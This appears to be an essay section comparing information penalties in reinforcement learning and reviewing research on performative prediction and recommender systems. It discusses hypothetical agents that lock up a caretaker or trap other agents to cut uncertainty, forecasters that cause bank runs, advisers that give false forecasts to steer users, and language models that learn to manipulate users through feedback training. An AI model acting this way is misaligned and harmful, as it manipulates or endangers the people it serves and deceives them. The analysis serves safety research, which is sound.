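The information-gain reward has the same form as the information cost in robust predictable control. Averaged over the codes that the encoder draws, that cost is

D(φ(· | s')‖m(· | z, a))

the divergence of the code's distribution after the new observation from the one that the model predicted. The information-gain reward is

D(q_t‖p(· | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}))

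the divergence of the belief after the new image from the one that the model predicted. Both predictions start from the previous latent state and action. One agent earns a bit when an observation settles a question with two equally likely answers, and the other pays λ for it.

The two agents' encoders are trained for different purposes, so we can't conclude that if one agent seeks out the busy room, the other flees it. Eysenbach and colleagues train their encoder on reward and an information penalty together, and it never has to reconstruct an observation. It can therefore leave the particles out of its code, and their movements then add nothing to the penalty. The encoder in IC2 has to support a reconstruction of the image, so its training favours recording the particles whether or not they matter to any task. The policy's reward does not train that encoder, so the policy can change its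 information gain only by changing what the agent sees.

IC2's model is trained with the same divergence as a penalty. It learns to keep its updated beliefs close to its predictions while still reconstructing the images, and the information-gain policy then seeks places where the model can't keep them close. In robust predictable control, the encoder and the policy are both trained to make the divergence small.

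Suppose a designer kept the reconstructing encoder and simply reversed the sign of the information-gain reward. When beliefs are nearly certain, the divergence is close to −log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which is the prediction error for the latent state. The result would be close to a prediction-error penalty on whatever the camera shows, and the agent would have a reason to hide in the dark room. The freedom to discard information is what removes that reason in robust predictable control. (This comparison has no published source.)

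Eysenbach and colleagues use "state" and "observation" interchangeably, and their encoder receives only the current observation. If a particle moves out of view, the new code doesn't record where it was. IC2's encoder uses the whole history, so its beliefs can cover things the agent saw earlier.

### A bits penalty in the dark room

Without a task, a bits penalty gives an agent no incentive to choose one room of TwoRoom over the other, or to tag anything. Similarly, it gave the agent no incentive to choose a silent room over a television showing white noise.

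A task can change this. Suppose the agent earns 1 unit of reward at each step for naming which of four places a particle occupies, and the particle jumps to a random one of the four at every step. Suppose also that the encoder has a memory, the prior is a predicted one, and the penalty is 0.05 per bit. Over 100 steps, leaving out the time that tagging takes:

| Strategy | Bits read | Reward minus penalty |
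|---|---|---|
| Watch the particle | 200 | 90 |
| Sit in the dark room and guess | 0 | 25 |
| Tag the particle and remember where it is | about 2 | about 99.9 |

The penalty therefore favours tagging, just as it favoured the clip in the matching task. Under a fixed prior, remembering would not lower the penalty, so tagging would not lower it either unless the agent always froze the particle in the same place. If the penalty were extremely high and tagging were impossible, the agent would mostly guess, but it could guess just as well in front of the particle as in the dark.

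A penalty on the information the policy uses favours the dark room only when the agent can do its task there with fewer bits, as with the plain corridor. If the agent carries parcels through one of the two rooms, the dark route saves bits only if the agent would otherwise have to dodge the particles. A penalty on the prediction error or entropy of its camera images would favour the dark route even if the particles passed harmlessly through the agent.

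## When the unpredictable part of the world is people or other agents

People can be much harder to predict than a jumping particle, and they also respond to what a robot does. Suppose a caretaker works in a building with four rooms and is equally likely to be in any of them at each step, whatever came before. A robot sweeps the hallway, and its state includes the caretaker's whereabouts. In bits per step, leaving aside everything else in the building:

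| What the caretaker does | Bits read, sweeping | Bits read, delivering tools | Prediction error | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders at random | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes a fixed round of the rooms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stays in one room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The third column uses the sequence count, for a robot that must bring tools to whichever room the caretaker is in.)

The incentives below are inferences from the definitions and have no published source. A penalty on bits gives the sweeping robot no reason to interfere with the caretaker, just as it gave the delivery robot on the pavement no reason to close the road. If the robot sometimes had to dodge the caretaker, it could use fewer bits by staying away. It has a reason to change what the caretaker does only if its task depends on the caretaker, as delivering tools would.

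A prediction-error penalty gives even the sweeping robot a reason to get the caretaker to follow a fixed round. Under a state-entropy penalty, the robot benefits only if the caretaker moves less or keeps to fewer rooms.

None of the three formulas distinguishes between ways of making the caretaker more predictable. The robot might sweep at fixed hours so that the caretaker finds it convenient to keep a timetable, or it might block doors.

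If the caretaker only seems random because the robot has yet to learn the rule behind the choices, the robot can learn it and the caretaker can carry on as before. But if the choice of room really is random, it doesn't help for the caretaker to announce it in advance. When the model has to predict the announcement too, the total is

H(announcement, room | past) = H(announcement | past) + H(room | announcement, past) = 2 + 0

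When the robot is told in advance, the surprise comes earlier but is just as large. A designer who wants the robot to benefit from the announcement should give it to the model without penalising errors in predicting it.

### When the agent gains by cooperating

Rhinehart and colleagues warn about this danger in their paper on IC2, which rewards an agent for keeping its beliefs stable. If several robots with such rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to end its uncertainty about them. Without safeguards, such an agent might also trap or destroy living things. They make an exception for an agent that estimates it could better avoid future uncertainty by cooperating. Their experiments included no living things or other learning agents, so they did not test this.

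Whether cooperation pays can depend on the penalty. Suppose the caretaker also looks after four lamps, each with a one in ten chance of being knocked on or off at each step, and resets them before the robot next looks. If the robot locks the caretaker in a room, nobody resets the lamps:

| Penalty, bits per step | Caretaker free, lamps always off | Caretaker locked in, lamps knocked about |
|---|---|---|
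| Prediction error | 2 | 1.88 |
| State entropy | 2 | 4 |

The state-entropy penalty favours leaving the caretaker free, and the prediction-error penalty slightly favours the lock. With a fifth lamp, both would favour freedom. But if the robot could clip the lamps itself, both would favour clipping them and locking the caretaker in. The caretaker is safe only while the robot has no better way of keeping order. (This example has no published source.)

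An agent can also stabilise others by gentler means. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, describe a volleyball player who steps back so that a hesitant teammate knows to go for the ball. Their robot estimates another agent's strategy in each round and maximises

(1 − β) × task reward − β × distance between the last two strategies

where β sets the weight on stability. They report that this helped robots earn task reward more efficiently in simulated driving, communication and manipulation.

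Wang and colleagues' penalty differs from all three penalties compared here. If a change of strategy counts as a distance of 1, a teammate who strictly alternates between two strategies receives a penalty of 1 per round, while one who picks between them at random receives only 0.5 on average. A prediction-error penalty would be higher for the random teammate, and a state-entropy penalty would be the same for both. Wang and colleagues chose to compare consecutive strategies because a partner who switches unpredictably between a few familiar ones is unsurprising by SMiRL's measure but hard to learn to play with.

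### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can affect people even if it only makes predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The influence can also make predictions less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their finances to game a credit model until it stops working.

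Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good forecast. A stable forecast is the best one for the world that results from making it, so retraining would not change it. An optimal forecast has the lowest loss once its influence on the world counts too. They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose that if a forecaster announces a probability h of heads, the true probability becomes 0.7 + 0.2(h − 0.5). Their formulas then give:

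| Forecast | Announced chance of heads | True chance | Average squared error | Entropy of the coin, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 | 0.827 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.811 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 | 0.784 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost 7 percentage points, but it has the lowest error because it makes the coin more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is well behaved and the world responds weakly enough to the forecast, repeated retraining reaches a stable forecast close to the optimal one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable forecasts can be far from optimal, and develop ways to minimise the loss that take the forecast's influence into account. When the forecast is about people, such a method rewards a system for influencing them.

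Retraining can make the world more predictable even without that reward. A forecaster who starts at 70% and refits after each batch of flips will announce 74%, then 74.8%, and approach 75%. The coin's entropy falls from 0.881 bits at a 70% chance of heads to 0.811. But if the coin responded in the opposite direction, with −0.2 in place of 0.2, retraining would settle at 66.7% and the entropy would rise to 0.918 bits. So retraining has no general tendency to make things predictable. (The figures for the reversed coin have no published source.)

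Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a prediction machine that might make self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell replied to it in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). In the discussion under that reply, Demski describes a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and then often does it. This makes the person's behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns the new patterns, especially the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski argues that the machine and the person can together arrive at self-fulfilling predictions even though the learning algorithm never searches for them.

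### When training rewards influence

Whether a predictor also has an incentive to make people regular depends on how it is trained. If it announces a distribution p, and outcome i then occurs with probability f_i(p), its average log-loss is

−Σ f_i(p) log p_i

A predictor can lower its prediction error by forecasting outcomes more accurately or by announcing something that changes them. Ordinary supervised training on fixed data rewards only accuracy, because the recorded outcomes stay the same whatever the model predicts. Training rewards changing the outcomes only if the model's score reflects the effect of its own output.

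An agent under a prediction-error penalty meets that condition automatically, since reinforcement learning credits actions with their consequences. The dispute in the comments on John_Maxwell's post was mainly about whether a pure predictor meets it too. John_Maxwell argued that the machine would model itself like any other object and would have no reason to seek self-fulfilling prophecies. Lukas Finnveden replied that training favours whatever predicts well, so it would favour a model that finds such prophecies if the model's predictions affected the data used to score it. Finnveden agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the model trained only on data it could not affect and then stopped learning.

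Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse the same distinction mathematically in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A proper scoring rule, such as log-loss, gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true beliefs, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. If training repeatedly adjusts the forecast while treating the outcome probabilities as fixed, it leads to an honest forecast under suitable conditions. If several honest forecasts are possible, the starting point determines which one training reaches. If training also accounts for how the forecast changes those probabilities, the best-scoring forecast is generally not honest. Among honest forecasts, expected log-loss equals the entropy of the outcome, so the best-scoring one makes the outcome as certain as possible.

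Their example is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, when readers who see the prediction may withdraw their money. They give a formula for the readers' response under which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct. According to that formula, a newspaper that started below 60% and kept retraining would end up at 10%, with an average log-loss of 0.47 bits. The forecast with the lowest log-loss of all, however, is a run probability of about 97%. It makes a run about 94% likely and has a loss of only 0.36 bits. An AI trained on that score with its influence included would therefore do best by causing a run. (The calculation from their formula has no published source.)

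Choosing a different scoring rule only partly solves the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for questions with two possible answers, some rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, if the forecast's influence is bounded. With three or more answers, no rule can do this in general.

### Predictions that people use to choose

Asking an adviser what would happen under each available action removes one way for it to influence the outcome but creates another. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a person who wants a certain outcome and can choose between two actions. The first gives a 50% chance of that outcome and the second 25%. An honest adviser would lead the person to take the first action and incur an expected log-loss of 1 bit. By claiming that the first action gives only a 20% chance, the adviser gets the person to take the second.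 Its forecast for the second action is accurate, and its expected loss is 0.81 bits. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the person doesn't take the first action.

Hudson's remedy is to make two or more predictors compete by subtracting the others' average score from each one's score. An easier question then raises every score equally, so no predictor gains by steering the person towards it. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained models on how their forecasts affected the choice. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the user's benefit stopped rising early. Competition prevented this and also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

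Training on recorded data does not guarantee safety either. Hudson notes that a model might learn to search for high-scoring predictions and, once deployed, factor its own influence on the result into that search. Selecting among models could also reward influence, even if training each one doesn't. As an extreme example, Hudson writes that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

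### An incentive that selection revealed

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. They built two small tests of the effect of selection, to see what makes a learner act on the incentive.

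In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one removes the noise from the other at the next step. If that noise has a variance of 1, such a forecast adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 at the next step. In the second test, a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point at the next step. The learner's training counts only immediate reward, so it should never cooperate.

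Standard learners passed both tests by ignoring the future gain. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process tunes the learners. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the loss and reward had not changed. Selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier sacrifices.

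Both looking further ahead and selection at every step could produce failures. Selection at every step could do so because a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, and so is in a better state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can make the same mistake without meta-learning. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner to occupy that copy. This reduced failures in both tests to near the level seen without meta-learning, though small populations with frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

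The researchers also simulated a news recommender trained to predict clicks. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, while users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The recommender could thus become more accurate by changing users' interests or by losing the users it predicted badly, which is a way of avoiding them. Context swapping did not work well here. Because the researchers built these reactions into the simulated users, the result shows that selection can amplify such an effect but not how strong it is in real people.

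### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*). The algorithm can then show users items they are likely to click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way.

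But rewarding clicks is not the same as rewarding predictability. Suppose a reader is in the mood for sport or politics, with equal odds each time, and clicks only on articles that match. A recommender that can't detect the mood gets a click half the time. It could get a click every time if the reader came to want only politics, or if the reader started clicking on both topics in any mood. A reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable but produces no reward. Russell's argument therefore works only if making people more predictable is an easier way to get clicks than making them less selective. A recommender rewarded for accuracy, like the one in the simulation, would score just as well with readers who never click as with readers who always do.

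The argument also holds only if training rewards the recommender for changing people. A model trained on old logs to predict which article a reader will click on next gets no such reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, attributes the incentive to optimising over a long horizon, since a system that does so can gain by making preferences easier to satisfy. The paper recommends that designers estimate and evaluate these preference shifts before deployment.

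There is little direct evidence for the claim. Recent studies support parts of the argument, but none of those described here tests whether a live recommender makes its users more predictable than they would otherwise be.

There is some support for the premise that predictable customers are worth more to a recommender. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that highly predictable customers were more likely to buy when shown personalised recommendations, while less predictable customers responded better to models of the market as a whole. This does not suggest that the recommender made customers predictable.

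Other work finds that choices narrow over time. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated 24 rounds of feedback between recommenders and users, using data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. Each user's consumption became steadily more concentrated in both datasets, even when recommendations had at first made it more varied. Users also grew more alike on Amazon, but not on Last.fm. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) tested news recommenders over repeated rounds and found that the entropy of article categories fell and repeat clicks rose for most of them.

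These measures resemble state entropy more than prediction error. They also don't distinguish a change in the person from a change in what the person sees. If a feed offers only politics, clicks become easier to predict even if the reader still likes sport just as much. The recommender has then made its observations more orderly without changing the hidden state, as the agent does when it closes the curtain on the lamp.

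People respond to recommendations, and recommenders learn from those responses. In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), cues about whether listeners would like a song changed how they rated it, and a "dislike" cue had more influence when listeners trusted the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a live platform. A temporary campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from the change, and the increase in engagement outlasted the campaign. The experiment demonstrates the whole feedback loop, but it measured engagement rather than predictability.

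For language models, the closest evidence comes from training on user approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on user feedback can learn manipulative strategies aimed at particular users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model with a reward based on real users' reactions. The model received more positive feedback in live tests, but the method also created opportunities to game the reward. Both methods reward a model for its effect on people, which is the condition the argument depends on. However, they reward favourable reactions, which a model can often get without making the person easier to predict.

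A direct test would randomly assign people to a recommender trained on long-term clicks or to one trained only on recorded choices. After some months, both groups would choose from the same varied menu without recommendations, and researchers would use equally good models to predict each group's choices. If the first group's choices were easier to predict, its recommender would have changed the people as well as their feeds.

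*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty for such a test. The more a predictor changes the people it learns from, the less it can learn from them about others. In the worst case, existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A recommender's rising accuracy among its own users is therefore weak evidence that it can predict people in general.
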